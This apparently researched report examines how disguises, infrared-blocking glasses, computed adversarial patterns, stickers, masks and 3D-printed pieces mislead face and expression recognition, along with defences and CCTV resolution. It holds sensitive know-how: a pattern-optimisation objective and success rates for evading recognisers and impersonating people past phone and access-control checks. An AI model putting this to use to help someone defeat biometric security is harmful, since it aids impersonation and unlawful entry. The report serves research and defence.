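The disguised faces still resembled their owners a little, which was enough to identify them among 38 other people but not among 3,000. Goggles had a similar effect on the other participants. Correct identifications fell from 67% to 11% among nine Indian participants and from 38% to 12% among eight Black participants. In groups this small, one person changes the result by 11 to 13 percentage points. Fabric had a less consistent effect, and the larger gallery made little difference to several of the results for these two groups.

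These figures count a failure whenever the top answer was wrong, but an investigator looking through a list of candidates might still have found the wearer further down. The team used only open-source software because it didn't want to send participants' faces to commercial services, which it expected to perform better.

When a disguise works, the system may identify the wearer as someone else, which can put that person under suspicion. In the 2023 tests, the systems confused white participants most often with one bearded participant from India. They made this mistake 55 times when the white participants were bare-faced and an average of about 95 times in each of the ten disguise settings, or about 950 times in total.

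A generic full-head mask hides the wearer's identity best because it replaces the face. The system detects the mask's face and aligns the image using the mask's features, so the embedding mostly represents the mask. When compared with the masked image, the wearer's own photograph scores about the same as a stranger's, as happened with the latex and card masks that Agarwal and colleagues tested.

The same mask should match itself, though, so a system could link sightings from different days without knowing who wore it. Ngan and colleagues mention a similar suggestion that a person who always wears a protective mask with the same distinctive pattern might become easier to identify.

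### Infrared-blocking glasses

Some phones and security cameras light the face with infrared, which people can't see. Infrared-blocking glasses reflect much of this light, so the lenses look black in infrared images and hide the eyes. Zenni, one maker, says its lenses reflect up to 80% of near-infrared light. Ordinary cameras use visible light, which passes through clear lenses, so the glasses don't hide the eyes from them.

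Independent trials fit this explanation. 404 Media's *Zenni's Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses Are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* reports that the glasses stopped Face ID from unlocking an iPhone and blacked out the wearer's eyes in infrared photographs. A normal daylight photograph would probably still work for a face search. The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* found that another brand, Reflectacles, also blocked iPhone face unlock. A home security camera still reported a person, but that alert requires only detecting a person, not identifying them.

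A test by IPVM, a security research group, is more relevant to surveillance than locking oneself out of a phone, which is evasion only in a technical sense. *Facial Recognition Blocking Glasses* (2026), a second-hand account by CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, reports that the glasses defeated none of the five video recognition systems IPVM tried. Sunglasses costing $25 did equally badly.

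CaraComp also reports that matches fell by about 90% in infrared conditions, but that under 850-nanometre light, which many night cameras use, the glasses hid no more of the face than ordinary sunglasses would in low light. Both findings can be true if hiding the eyes causes most of the drop, as the results with goggles suggest. The glasses would then help only while a camera was using infrared, and not after it switched back to visible light in the morning.

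## Can a printed pattern on a mask, glasses or sticker mislead the recogniser?

Printed patterns have misled recognisers in most video frames when researchers could study or query the software beforehand, but they work less well against unfamiliar commercial systems. In a March 2026 test on a commercial camera, a pattern originally designed for a face mask hid people in 28% of trials, and the best newer pattern hid them in 56%. Impersonating a chosen person with a flat pattern is harder still, although 3D-printed pieces have fooled phones and door-entry systems.

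### How a pattern differs from a disguise

Unlike a disguise, which covers or reshapes the features that identify someone, an adversarial pattern can leave most of the face bare, so a friend might recognise the wearer at once. A computer selects the pattern's colours and shapes for their effect on the recogniser's embedding, and they needn't mean anything to a person. CV Dazzle, by contrast, came from an artist's study of how one face detector worked.

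*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) gives one explanation of why a pattern can mislead a recogniser. Each unit in a neural network adds up many inputs, so slight changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the output. When the team altered whole faces in image files, an average change of 1.7 units per pixel was enough to fool the network every time. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units, which would obscure such a subtle change. A physical pattern therefore has to be strong enough to survive printing and photography, which generally makes it visible.

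### The objective

To design a pattern for evasion, the computer searches for the pattern p that minimises

E[cos(f(A(x, p, t)), e)] + λ · TV(p)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The pattern |
| x | A photograph of a person who will wear it |
| t | A random combination of head pose, lighting, placement and printing error |
| A(x, p, t) | A simulated picture of that person wearing the pattern under those conditions |
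| f | The recognition network, which turns the picture into an embedding |
| e | The embedding of the person's reference photograph |
| cos | Cosine similarity |
| E | The average over many photographs and conditions |
| TV(p) | Total variation, which is high when neighbouring points differ sharply in colour |
| λ | The weight given to smoothness |

Averaging matters because a pattern that works in one picture may fail when the wearer turns slightly, and the smoothness term matters because cameras blur abrupt changes between tiny dots. Suppose λ is 0.1. One pattern gives an average similarity of 0.10 and a total variation of 0.9, while another gives a similarity of 0.14 and a variation of 0.2. Their totals are 0.19 and 0.16, so the search selects the second pattern. It fools the simulated recogniser slightly less well but is more likely to work once printed. Sharif and colleagues also penalised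 colours that a printer couldn't reproduce.

For impersonation, the computer instead raises the similarity to a target, so the first term becomes −E[cos(f(A(x, p, t)), e′)], where e′ is the target's embedding.

The search is easiest in a white-box test, where the researchers know the network's structure and all its internal values, so they can calculate how changing each point of the pattern would alter the embedding. In a black-box test, they either send the system many trial images and watch its scores, or design the pattern on a network they do know and hope it also works on the system being tested.

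### Eyeglass frames and patches

Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on the fronts of glasses, and three of the authors wore them. They targeted two white-box networks they had trained themselves, one to choose among ten known people and the other among 143. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly.

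The networks misidentified the wearers in 80% to 100% of the evasion images. The 80% was for a man wearing larger frames, after his first pair had failed in every image. He was the only one of the ten people in that network's training set who wore glasses, and the authors suspect that the network had come to associate glasses with him.

Impersonation was less reliable. Four of the six attempts to impersonate randomly chosen people succeeded in 88% to 100% of images, and the other two in about 16%. When the team counted only matches above a confidence threshold, the first four success rates became 48%, 75%, 100% and 100%, and the other two fell to zero. Even the successes are weak evidence about systems that can reject a face as unknown, or that search a gallery of millions.

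The same team's later paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), presents a more general way to build requirements such as an ordinary appearance into the search.

Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019), in *On adversarial patches*, turned to ArcFace. Two authors wore greyscale patches designed for impersonation. The average similarities for the glasses show how much of a pattern's effect can disappear before anyone wears it:

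| Pictures | Similarity to the wearer | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Bare face | 0.65–0.70 | Below 0.30 |
| Pictures used to design the pattern | 0.041 | 0.648 |
| New pictures, pattern added digitally | 0.317 | 0.451 |
| Printed glasses worn by a person | 0.305 | 0.363 |

The similarity to the target fell by about 0.20 with new photographs, and by another 0.09 with real glasses. In this case, fitting the pattern too closely to a few pictures lowered the similarity more than printing it did. At City Sentinel's threshold of 0.35, the final average would count as a match to the target. At a threshold of 0.40, the wearer would go unrecognised but would not pass as anyone else.

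A forehead patch gave similar results, while a nose patch worked digitally but failed when printed. The tests were small, using five photographs of the worn glasses and three of the forehead patch.

### Ordinary stickers in computed positions

Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, avoided the printing problem by using ordinary decorative stickers. Their software searched for a position and angle on the face that would mislead the recogniser without covering the eyes or mouth. It needed the identities and scores that the network returned for hundreds of trial images, but not the network's internal values.

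In digital tests on 1,000 photographs from each of two public collections, stickers caused misidentification in 43% to 82% of cases, depending on the sticker, network and collection. Impersonation succeeded in 30% to 51% of cases, but the target was always the person the network had ranked second most likely. Impersonating a particular account holder would usually be harder.

The physical results look stronger. As nine people turned their heads, FaceNet misidentified them in 93% to 98% of frames, SphereFace in 83% to 91% and CosFace in 82% to 87%. When the software chose the position without accounting for the curvature of the face, the rates across all three networks fell to between 33% and 60%. The paper describes the nine as "some subjects", so they may not represent everyone tested, and it doesn't say how far they turned their heads.

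### The Adversarial Mask experiment

Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) reported the largest physical test of a computed pattern on a face mask in *Adversarial Mask*. They used photographs of 100 people to design a single pattern to hide any wearer, whereas earlier patterns were usually made for one person. They printed the pattern on fabric and on paper. Fifteen men and 15 women walked along a corridor towards a network camera, once with a bare face and once in each of six masks.

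| Worn by the participant | Frames in which the system recognised them |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.83% |
| Ordinary blue mask | 53.04% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.76% |
| Mask showing a man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Mask showing a woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Computed pattern on fabric | 5.72% |
| Computed pattern on paper | 4.61% |

Fabric worked slightly less well than paper, which Zolfi and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of reproducing the colours on cloth. Random colours had no more effect than plain blue, so a busy pattern alone isn't enough. The photographs of other people's faces had a much larger effect, and the computed pattern resembled the lower part of a man's face. Pautov and colleagues also saw rough facial features in their patches. Part of the effect may therefore come from giving the network false features to measure, much as a prosthetic would, but without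 changing the face's shape.

The percentages cover only frames in which the software found a face. The system counted a person as identified if at least seven of ten consecutive frames matched. By that rule, it identified one of the 30 people when they wore the fabric mask with the computed pattern, and at least 25 of the 30 in each of the other comparison masks. The mask showing somebody else's lower face prevented recognition in about 70% of frames but hid at most five of the 30 people, because one short run of mostly matching frames was enough to identify someone. The frame-by-frame rates for stickers and patches may overstate concealment from a video system in the same way.

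This was a white-box test on ArcFace, the network used to design the pattern. At the match threshold of 0.38, about 1% of strangers matched, which is loose for a watchlist. A stricter threshold would have made hiding easier. But the recogniser had no special training for masks, so even a blue mask reduced recognition by more than 20 percentage points. To make the test harder, the team added digitally masked versions of the participants' faces to the reference photographs. Ordinary masks hardly affect the best recent algorithms in NIST's tests. If those algorithms ignore the covered area and rely on the eye region, a pattern on the mask should have much less effect.

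### Computed makeup and 3D-printed meshes

Makeup can carry a computed pattern without adding an object to the face. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues describe AdvMakeup, a neural network that designs eye shadow intended both to alter the embedding and to look natural. They also cover patterned medical bandages, and face masks whose style the software chooses for impersonation. They note that claims that such designs are inconspicuous rest mostly on argument, not on measurements of what people notice. Makeup patterns must also still work when applied by hand, which is less exact than printing.

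A flat patch can also look wrong on a depth map when a system checks for a real face. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead designed coloured 3D-printed pieces that cover part of the face and follow its shape. Volunteers wore them in 50 pairings of attacker and target.

On three commercial recognition services, the average similarity to the target rose from 9–24% to 75–84%. Four commercial PAD services classified 41 to 48 of the 50 attacks as real faces, an APCER of 82% to 96%. The team then tested four complete devices, two phones and two access-control systems. One accepted 23 of 50 attacks, and the others accepted 6, 7 and 3 of 10 attacks each. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, so these results can't be used to rank the devices.

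The IAPAR of 30% to 70% is not far below that of the full silicone mask in Chen and colleagues' 2026 test. The results may be close because Yang and colleagues began each design with an estimate of the target's face and then adjusted its shape and colour. In a digital comparison, designs that started from the target fooled a commercial service in 85% of cases, against 45% for those that started from random noise. The meshes are therefore partly masks of the target, not just patterns that exploit the network.

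### Transfer to unfamiliar systems

An attacker outside a laboratory rarely has a copy of the recogniser. A pattern made for one network may also mislead another, because both learned from similar photographs and respond to similar features, but it usually works less well.

Yang and colleagues measured the loss for impersonation with designs in the shape of glasses. They used ArcFace to design them for 400 pairs of people and tested them digitally on other recognisers:

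| Design | ArcFace | Three other open networks | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pattern | 95.3% | 15.0–26.3% | 3.8% |
| Flat pattern averaged over simulated conditions | 99.0% | 34.5–49.0% | 16.3% |
| 3D mesh | 96.5% | 59.0–71.0% | 53.8% |

A flat pattern that almost always fooled ArcFace fooled the commercial service between one time in 27 and one time in six. Wei, Guo and Yu saw a similar drop in evasion success when they transferred earlier glasses and hat designs to three networks, where the designs worked in only 10% to 29% of cases.

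Zolfi and colleagues' patterns transferred better, but between closely related networks. A pattern designed for a 100-layer ArcFace network cut the average similarity on that network from about 0.7 to about 0.1. On ArcFace networks with 50, 34 and 18 layers, the similarity was 0.17, 0.18 and 0.28, all below the 0.38 threshold. In the corridor videos, the masks also had a similar effect on networks that the team hadn't used to design them.

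A pattern designed using one network can appear to work better on another. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, designed a greyscale forehead patch using only ArcFace's similarity scores. When ten people wore it while walking towards a camera, ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%.

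FaceNet's result is probably due largely to its weakness as a recogniser. In the digital tests, a plain grey rectangle on the forehead fooled it in 16% to 24% of cases, compared with about 2% for ArcFace. A picture of another person's forehead fooled FaceNet in 64% to 68% of cases and ArcFace in 6%. The paper gives no physical results for a plain patch, so it is unclear how much the computed pattern added on real faces. The team also did not test a commercial system.

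*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised patterns against a commercial recognition camera whose workings the team didn't know. Five volunteers held a phone near their mouth with the pattern on its screen. Three older methods prevented recognition in 24% to 28% of trials, with the Adversarial Mask method at 28%. The team's two new methods, which used three open networks to design each pattern, prevented it in 48% and 56%. According to the paper, a blank screen or a random pattern in the same place didn't prevent recognition.

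The drop to 28% can't all be due to transfer, since Zolfi and colleagues designed their pattern to wrap round the lower face, not to sit on a small flat screen. The 2026 paper argues that a screen removes the need for smooth patterns, but only the smooth version reached 56%. With only five volunteers, that difference may be chance. Holding a lit phone over one's mouth is also conspicuous.

### Angle, distance and software updates

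Most physical tests cover people who face the camera fairly directly. Kaznacheev and colleagues limited head movements to 15 degrees. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a later set of glasses, which its designers optimised over many poses and tested across about 17 degrees of sideways turn, 13 degrees up or down and 4 degrees of tilt. A ceiling camera can easily view faces from steeper angles. A steep view distorts the pattern, but it also makes ordinary recognition harder, so a fair test would need bare-faced pictures from the same angle.

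Lighting has had little effect in the few comparisons available. Kaznacheev and colleagues report slightly more misidentification outdoors than indoors, although they also list indoor-only physical testing as a limitation. None of the figures for walking participants are broken down by distance, even though greater distance removes fine detail from both the pattern and the face.

The camera also alters the pattern before it reaches the recogniser. Wei and colleagues' survey reports that early patterns lost much of their effect to lens distortion, sensor noise, colour correction and video compression. Designers have since simulated the camera when searching for effective patterns. Wei and colleagues still find too few tests of whether patterns work across different systems and match thresholds, and of how well they survive wear and washing.

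A software update changes the recogniser, but a printed pattern stays the same. The transfer results suggest that a pattern could survive a minor update to a similar network but lose much of its effect if the new network is different. Petrelli and colleagues' patterned fabric, which they hadn't computed against a particular network, hid people much less well from the 2024 system than from the 2023 one. The owner of a printed mask would have no warning that an update had made it less effective.

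### Defences against patterns

In adversarial training, developers add pictures of attacks to the training data, labelled with the wearer's true identity. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, call it the most popular defence, but warn that it takes longer than ordinary training and leaves networks open to other kinds of attack. The second problem appeared in the sticker experiments, where training on a particular sticker reduced its success rate by 16 to 19 percentage points (from 76% to 60% on FaceNet, for example), but training on a different sticker reduced it by only 2 to 3 points.

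Another approach is to find the suspicious area and remove its influence. Zolfi and colleagues digitally pasted a plain blue mask over the patterned one in their corridor videos. Recognition rose from 5.72% to 57.3%, slightly above the rate for people who really wore blue masks. The substitution removed almost all of the pattern's effect, leaving the loss that any mask would cause. It works because face masks are easy to find and always cover roughly the same area, unlike stickers and bandages, which can be anywhere.

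*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) covers more general methods. Some look for small regions with an unusually large influence on the network's decision. Another compares local features of the suspect face with those of the reference photograph, which suits one-to-one checks because the system already has a claimed identity to compare against. DIFFender uses an image-generating model to produce several cleaned versions of a picture, treats the areas where they differ as a likely patch, and fills in those areas. The filled-in skin is a guess and can't show what the wearer really looks like underneath. Kilany and Mahfouz note that cleaning only the pictures flagged as attacks avoids altering genuine faces and wrongly rejecting more users.

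A system could also combine several recognisers and, to prevent impersonation, accept a face only if all of them agreed. The flat glasses pattern that fooled ArcFace 99% of the time and the commercial service 16% of the time could then pass at most 16% of the time, but the system would reject more genuine users. To catch evasion, it would instead raise an alert if any recogniser found a match, which would produce more false alarms. Similar recognisers would add little. When Zolfi and colleagues designed a pattern on a network called MagFace, the average similarity was 0.07 on MagFace, 0.26 on ArcFace and 0.20 on CosFace, so all three would usually have missed the wearer at a threshold of 0.38. Adding a recogniser that uses only the eye region would help more against a patterned mask. Attackers can respond by designing against several networks at once, as Leonenkova and colleagues did.

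The simplest defence is to reject covered faces. A border gate or banking app can prompt the user to remove a mask, sticker or pair of glasses and try again, and can refer anyone who can't to staff. That inconveniences people with bandages or religious face coverings, and it raises BPCER if the software treats them as attackers. A surveillance system can't make people uncover their faces, but it can alert staff to a covered face, which is practical at a bank entrance but not in a crowd where many people wear masks. This defence also works only if the software detects the covering, and the four commercial services that Yang and colleagues tested accepted most of the 3D-printed pieces as real faces.

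## Can coverings and false skin mislead expression recognition?

Ordinary coverings can badly mislead expression recognition. In *Emotion Categorization from Faces of People with Sunglasses and Facemasks*, Shehu, Browne and Eisenbarth (2021) tested a classifier that labelled 98.6% of bare faces correctly but only 26.3% of the same faces with a protective mask drawn on. There appear to be no published tests of silicone masks, prosthetics or worn adversarial patterns on expression software. The claim that these would mislead the software is an inference, based mainly on how they hide or weaken facial movements.

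### No face, a fixed label or a weakened movement

A covering can stop the software from finding a usable face. *Analysis of face detection, face landmarking, and face recognition performance* (2022) reports that protective masks lowered the accuracy of two face detectors by 21 and 24 percentage points and roughly doubled or tripled errors in placing facial landmarks. The software may then return no expression, which an operator can notice, or crop the face badly and return a wrong one.

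If the software finds a face, it may judge emotion from the covering's fixed features, as people readily do. In *The visual perception of emotion from masks*, Norman and Wheeler (2020) asked 51 adults to rate photographs of 32 masks made of materials such as wood and stone. Some masks looked intensely happy, sad or angry to them because the makers had included features such as drooping eyes or tightly pressed lips. A silicone mask with a downturned mouth might likewise lead a classifier to choose "sad", but the study didn't test any software.

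The software may also detect the wearer's own movements but mislabel them because the covering has weakened them. To check whether it is responding to these movements, researchers could film the wearer making several expressions. If the label never changes, the software is probably classifying the mask.

### What a mask hides and what silicone absorbs

A typical happy face combines action unit 12 (raised lip corners) with action unit 6 (raised cheeks and creased skin around the eyes). A protective mask hides the lip corners and much of the cheeks, so a polite smile that barely involves the eyes may be undetectable in a still picture. Lowered brows, raised brows and widened eyes stay visible, so the mask hides less of the evidence for anger, surprise or fear.

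A full-face silicone mask covers the brows and cheeks too, but it passes on some of their movement. The wearer's face pushes against the inside of the mask, and the soft material absorbs part of the movement before it reaches the outer surface. In *Hyper-realistic face masks*, Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2017) report that smiles and frowns generally looked muted and that subtle expressions often disappeared. They expect little loss of large movements such as opening the jaw. They present this as an informal observation and give no measurements.

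Suppose a program reports a smile when the lip corners rise by 3 millimetres, and a mask halves any movement beneath it. A broad smile of 8 millimetres would appear as 4 and still be detected, but a slight smile of 4 millimetres would appear as 2 and be missed. These numbers are invented, but real programs do struggle with faint movements. *Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding* compared three programs with electrodes that record muscle activity and found the programs less sensitive and less accurate.

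Silicone doesn't necessarily block an expression. In *A Face Robot which Imitates Human Musculoskeletal Skin System*, Kaneko, Yoshimura and colleagues (2026) built a robot face with 65 artificial muscles and tried to reproduce 47 action units. The robot reproduced 40 without its silicone skin and 30 with it. Raised lip corners, lowered brows and a wrinkled nose all remained visible with the skin on. The team attributed the ten losses to the robot's construction, such as a tongue that was too short and a poor connection between the eyelid muscles and the skin, rather than to the silicone absorbing movement.

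The robot is only a loose analogy for a mask, because its muscles pull on the skin through connectors, while a mask rests on the wearer's face. Kaneko and colleagues also recorded only whether they could see each movement, not how far the skin moved, so a half-strength smile would have counted as a success.

### Tests on covered faces

Shehu and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, VGG19, on posed expressions from the public CK+ collection. They tested it on 350 other pictures, 50 for each of seven expressions, and digitally added the coverings to the test pictures only. Random guessing would have been right 14.3% of the time.

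| Covering drawn on the picture | Accuracy of the best model | Average over 30 training runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Clear visor | 94.3% | 90.0% |
| Sunglasses | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| Mask with a clear window over the mouth | 48.9% | 35.4% |
| Full mask | 26.3% | 22.8% |

The bare-face accuracy is probably too high. The team picked the test pictures at random from the same video sequences as the training pictures, so the classifier had probably trained on nearly identical frames of the same people.

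Hiding the mouth explains only part of the drop. With the windowed mask, which left the mouth visible, the classifier still correctly labelled 94% of happy faces and 98% of surprised ones, but none of the sad or disgusted ones.

With the full mask, the classifier was most accurate on angry faces, at 84%, but it also labelled 74% of happy faces and 68% of neutral faces as angry. It gave that label to 63% of all the masked pictures, and only about one in five of the pictures it labelled angry showed an angry face. Shehu and colleagues suggest that accuracy was high for anger because the brows and forehead stayed visible. The errors on neutral faces suggest that the classifier was partly responding to the mask itself when it chose "angry".

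People make less alarming mistakes than software does. Shehu, Eisenbarth and Browne (2021), in *When faces are partially covered*, report that human viewers mostly called unclear expressions neutral. *A comparison of humans and machine learning classifiers categorizing emotion from faces* (2022) tested three neural networks and found that changing the balance of expressions in the training pictures changed which mistakes they made.

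*Masked Student Dataset of Expressions* (Sola and Gera, 2022) provides the best evidence on real masks. Sola and Gera photographed 142 volunteers, all Indian and nearly all male, who posed seven expressions with bare faces and again in their own masks. A network trained and tested on bare faces was right 65.4% of the time, compared with 45.9% for the same type of network trained and tested on masked faces. Much of the loss therefore remained even after training on masked faces.

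*The effect of masks on the recognition of facial expressions* (Leitner, Meurer and colleagues, 2022) provides a human comparison. The researchers showed 267 people short videos of two actors with and without a real surgical mask. The table gives the percentage of each expression that viewers labelled correctly, first on bare faces and then on masked ones.

| Expression | Software, drawn masks (Shehu and colleagues) | Software, real masks (Sola and Gera) | People, real masks on video (Leitner and colleagues) |
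|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 98 → 84 | 59 → 43 | 73 → 42 |
| Disgust | 100 → 18 | 57 → 32 | 80 → 48 |
| Fear | 98 → 22 | 46 → 15 | 86 → 85 |
| Happiness | 98 → 14 | 81 → 47 | 96 → 88 (sincere smile), 93 → 91 (polite smile) |
| Neutral | 96 → 22 | 95 → 56 | 94 → 95 |
| Sadness | 100 → 12 | 50 → 34 | 60 → 27 |
| Surprise | 100 → 12 | 78 → 73 | Not tested |

Recognition of surprise fell from 100% to 12% in one software test but only from 78% to 73% in the other. The difference is most likely due to training. Raised brows and wide eyes are visible above a mask, but a classifier trained only on unmasked faces may not be able to use them. The drop in the first test therefore probably overstates how much information a mask removes.

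Real masks reduced the software's correct labels for fear by about two thirds, the largest drop for any expression, while people recognised fear as well as they did without masks. People also recognised nearly all the masked smiles. Leitner and colleagues suggest that a smile lifts and wrinkles the mask, which viewers can see in a video. Neither software test used video, so software that analyses video might do better on smiles.

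There is less evidence on makeup. *Elements of Active Continuous Learning and Uncertainty Self-Awareness* (Selitskiy, 2025) used photographs of 21 people, many of them in artistic makeup, wigs, glasses or masks. Seven networks voting together labelled 39.6% of the expressions correctly. The paper gives no separate figure for bare faces, so it's unclear how much of the error came from the makeup.

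### Patterns computed to change the expression label

Digital attacks on expression classifiers work well. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) reports results for APViT, an existing classifier that was right on 92.0% of unaltered pictures. Three attacks cut its accuracy to 69.6%, 38.6% and 16.5%. The most damaging, APGD, calculates changes to the image from the network's internal values.

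All three attacks change the image file, not the face. In tests of identity recognition, patterns have still worked when printed and worn on the face, so a similar pattern might also work against expression software. But expressions stretch and fold the skin or fabric that carries the pattern, so a pattern designed for a neutral face could stop working as soon as the wearer smiled.

Testing a silicone mask would be simpler because muscle sensors on the wearers' skin could confirm that they made the same movements with and without it. Researchers could then attribute any change in the software's output to the mask.

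### What counts as fooling the software?

Expression labels have no clear right answer, unlike identity in an impersonation attack, where the wearer either is or isn't the account holder. A label needn't match the wearer's feelings, and people may disagree about which expression a face shows. When seven volunteers checked Sola and Gera's photographs, at least one objected to the label on 288 of about 2,000.

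A person can mislead the software without any device by smiling on purpose. The volunteers in CK+ and in Sola and Gera's collection posed their expressions, and the tests counted "happy" as the correct label for a posed smile, whatever the volunteer felt.

Software also recognises deliberate expressions best. The Donders Institute's *The misperceptions about perceiving emotion* reports that three systems averaged about 80% accuracy on deliberate expressions and 40% on more natural ones from films, many of which they labelled neutral. DCU's *New Artificial Intelligence research from Dr Damien Dupré* reports that eight commercial classifiers did worse than human observers in a test, especially on spontaneous expressions. A "neutral" label on someone in a silicone mask is therefore weak evidence that the mask damped the expression, unless the same software recognised the same expression on the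 bare face.

Doubts about the scientific basis of emotion inference also influenced the law. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Making expression recognition harder to mislead

Training on covered faces is the obvious remedy, but the kind of training picture matters. Sola and Gera trained a network on faces with digitally drawn masks and tested it on faces with real masks, where it reliably recognised only surprised and neutral expressions. Collections of pictures with real coverings are growing, and *Rethinking Occlusion in FER* (2025) introduced one called Occlu-FER, with 6,838 training pictures and 880 for validation.

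Mixing bare and masked faces in training can also make the software worse at both. When Sola and Gera did this, accuracy fell from 65.4% to 55.9% on bare faces and from 45.9% to 44.2% on masked ones. They got better results by training on pairs of pictures of the same person making the same expression with and without a mask, and penalising the network for representing the two differently. On a smaller set of matched pictures, this raised accuracy from 56.3% to 60.0% on bare faces and from 43.7% to 48.1% on masked ones. Heat maps showed the network relying more on the eyes and forehead and less on the mask.

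Other networks learn to give more weight to informative regions of the face. One of them, SCAN, reached 57.3% on the masked faces in the matched set, but it was about six times larger than the ordinary network and had already been trained on another large expression collection. RAN, also designed for covered faces, scored 41.5%, slightly below the ordinary network. In the paper that introduced SCAN, *Landmark Guidance Independent Spatio-channel Attention and Complementary Context Information* (2020), its accuracy still fell by 13 to 14 percentage points on drawn masks. *Automatic facial emotion recognition at the COVID-19 pandemic time* describes a system that is about 10% less accurate when it uses only the upper face instead of the whole face, and that still confuses anger with fear and sadness.

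Giving more weight to the visible parts of the face should help much less against a full-face silicone mask, which leaves little visible apart from the eyes. Voice and body movements offer other evidence. *Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on videos with the face, the sound or both degraded. With facial details degraded, one model scored only 46.8 out of 100 with sound and 30.8 without it, while another scored 49.8 and 37.3. A silicone mask might also affect the voice, since Sanders and colleagues expect its lips to interfere with sounds such as "b" and "f".

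The system in *Decoding Emotions* (2024) analyses sound waves reflected from the face instead of camera images. After training on bare faces only, it recognised 91.8% of expressions on people wearing protective masks. It hasn't been shown to work through silicone, and if the silicone's outer surface barely moves, reflected sound may reveal little more than a camera does.

The software can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Selitskiy trained an extra network to estimate how many of the seven expression networks were right, and to flag answers as untrustworthy when the estimate was low. The published rates imply that the system would have answered for about 23% of the pictures and been correct on about 65% of those, compared with 40% when it answered for all of them. In a further experiment, a person supplied the correct labels for up to 1% of the test pictures so that the networks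 could retrain during the test. This raised accuracy on identity from 57% to 85%, but accuracy on expressions fell from 29% to 20%.

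## Do masks work against low-resolution CCTV?

A full-face mask should hide its wearer on low-resolution CCTV at least as well as on a good camera, though the footage may be too poor for a recogniser to identify even a bare face. It is less clear whether a recogniser would mistake the wearer for the person the mask depicts on such footage, because the main surveillance studies tested how well software detects masks, not how recognisers identify the people wearing them. In the best known of these studies, a 2023 competition using very poor images, the winning detector missed 5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of genuine faces.

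### Pixels per metre and pixels per face

The number of pixels across a face depends on how wide a scene the camera covers at the face's distance. A high-definition picture is 1,920 pixels wide. If it covers a scene 6 metres wide, each metre gets 320 pixels, and a face 16 centimetres wide gets about 51. If it covers 20 metres, each metre gets 96 pixels and the face about 15. A 4K camera has twice as many pixels across, which doubles these figures.

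The international standard for planning CCTV, IEC 62676-4, sets seven levels of pixel density. The current edition, IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), replaced all but two of the densities in the 2014 edition. The face and scene widths below are calculated with the same arithmetic.

| Level | Pixels per metre | Pixels across a 16 cm face | Widest scene for a 1,920-pixel picture | Purpose |
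|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | 3 | 96 m | Following objects and movement |
| Outline | 40 | 6 | 48 m | Following objects and movement |
| Discern | 80 | 13 | 24 m | Following objects and movement |
| Perceive | 125 | 20 | 15 m | Following objects and movement |
| Characterise | 250 | 40 | 7.7 m | Describing a person's type, gait and actions |
| Validate | 500 | 80 | 3.8 m | Recognising a known person |
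| Scrutinise | 1,500 | 240 | 1.3 m | Identifying a person |

Michael Meissner, who led the revision, explains in Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* (2025) that 500 pixels per metre is enough for most face recognition software. The 6-metre scene falls short of that, and the 20-metre scene reaches only the "discern" level. Under the 2014 edition, 250 pixels per metre was supposed to allow identification "beyond reasonable doubt", so the 6-metre scene would have met that threshold. Meissner writes, however, that leading forensic experts consider such certainty impossible from video.

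The top level is based on passport photographs. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (Igene, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a recommended minimum of 90 pixels between the eyes for high-quality face images. At 1,500 pixels per metre, eyes 63 millimetres apart are 95 pixels apart in the image. They are 20 pixels apart in the 6-metre scene and 6 pixels apart in the 20-metre scene.

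These densities assume the best conditions. Motion blur, darkness, compression and a steep camera angle can all leave less detail than the pixel count would lead one to expect.

### Why low resolution cuts both ways

Each pixel covers about 3 millimetres of the face in the 6-metre scene and about 10 millimetres in the 20-metre scene. Both are too coarse to show pores or a narrow gap between a mask's eye opening and the wearer's skin. The fine detail of an adversarial pattern blends into an average colour. Wei and colleagues add that software for removing image noise may also remove an adversarial patch.

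Low resolution also gives the recogniser less information. If it works on crops 112 pixels wide, it has to enlarge a 15-pixel face about sevenfold, which adds no real detail. Wei and colleagues' survey lists very low-resolution cameras as a way to protect privacy, because they never record an identifiable face.

A mask and a poor image both tend to lower the wearer's similarity to their own photograph, which helps with evasion. For impersonation, a poor image hides the mask's flaws but also removes some of its likeness to the target, so the similarity score could rise or fall.

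To separate the mask's effect from the camera's, a study needs the same people to walk past the same cameras with and without the mask, at several distances. The recogniser must compare every recording with the same reference photographs at the same threshold. These invented results show why:

| Share of people recognised | 320 pixels per metre | 96 pixels per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Bare face | 95% | 40% |
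| Mask | 30% | 10% |

In the wider scene, the system misses 60% of people without masks and 90% of the same people with masks, so the mask adds only 30 percentage points. In the closer scene, it adds 65. A study that filmed only masked people from far away would overstate the mask's effect, because the system would have missed many of them without masks too.

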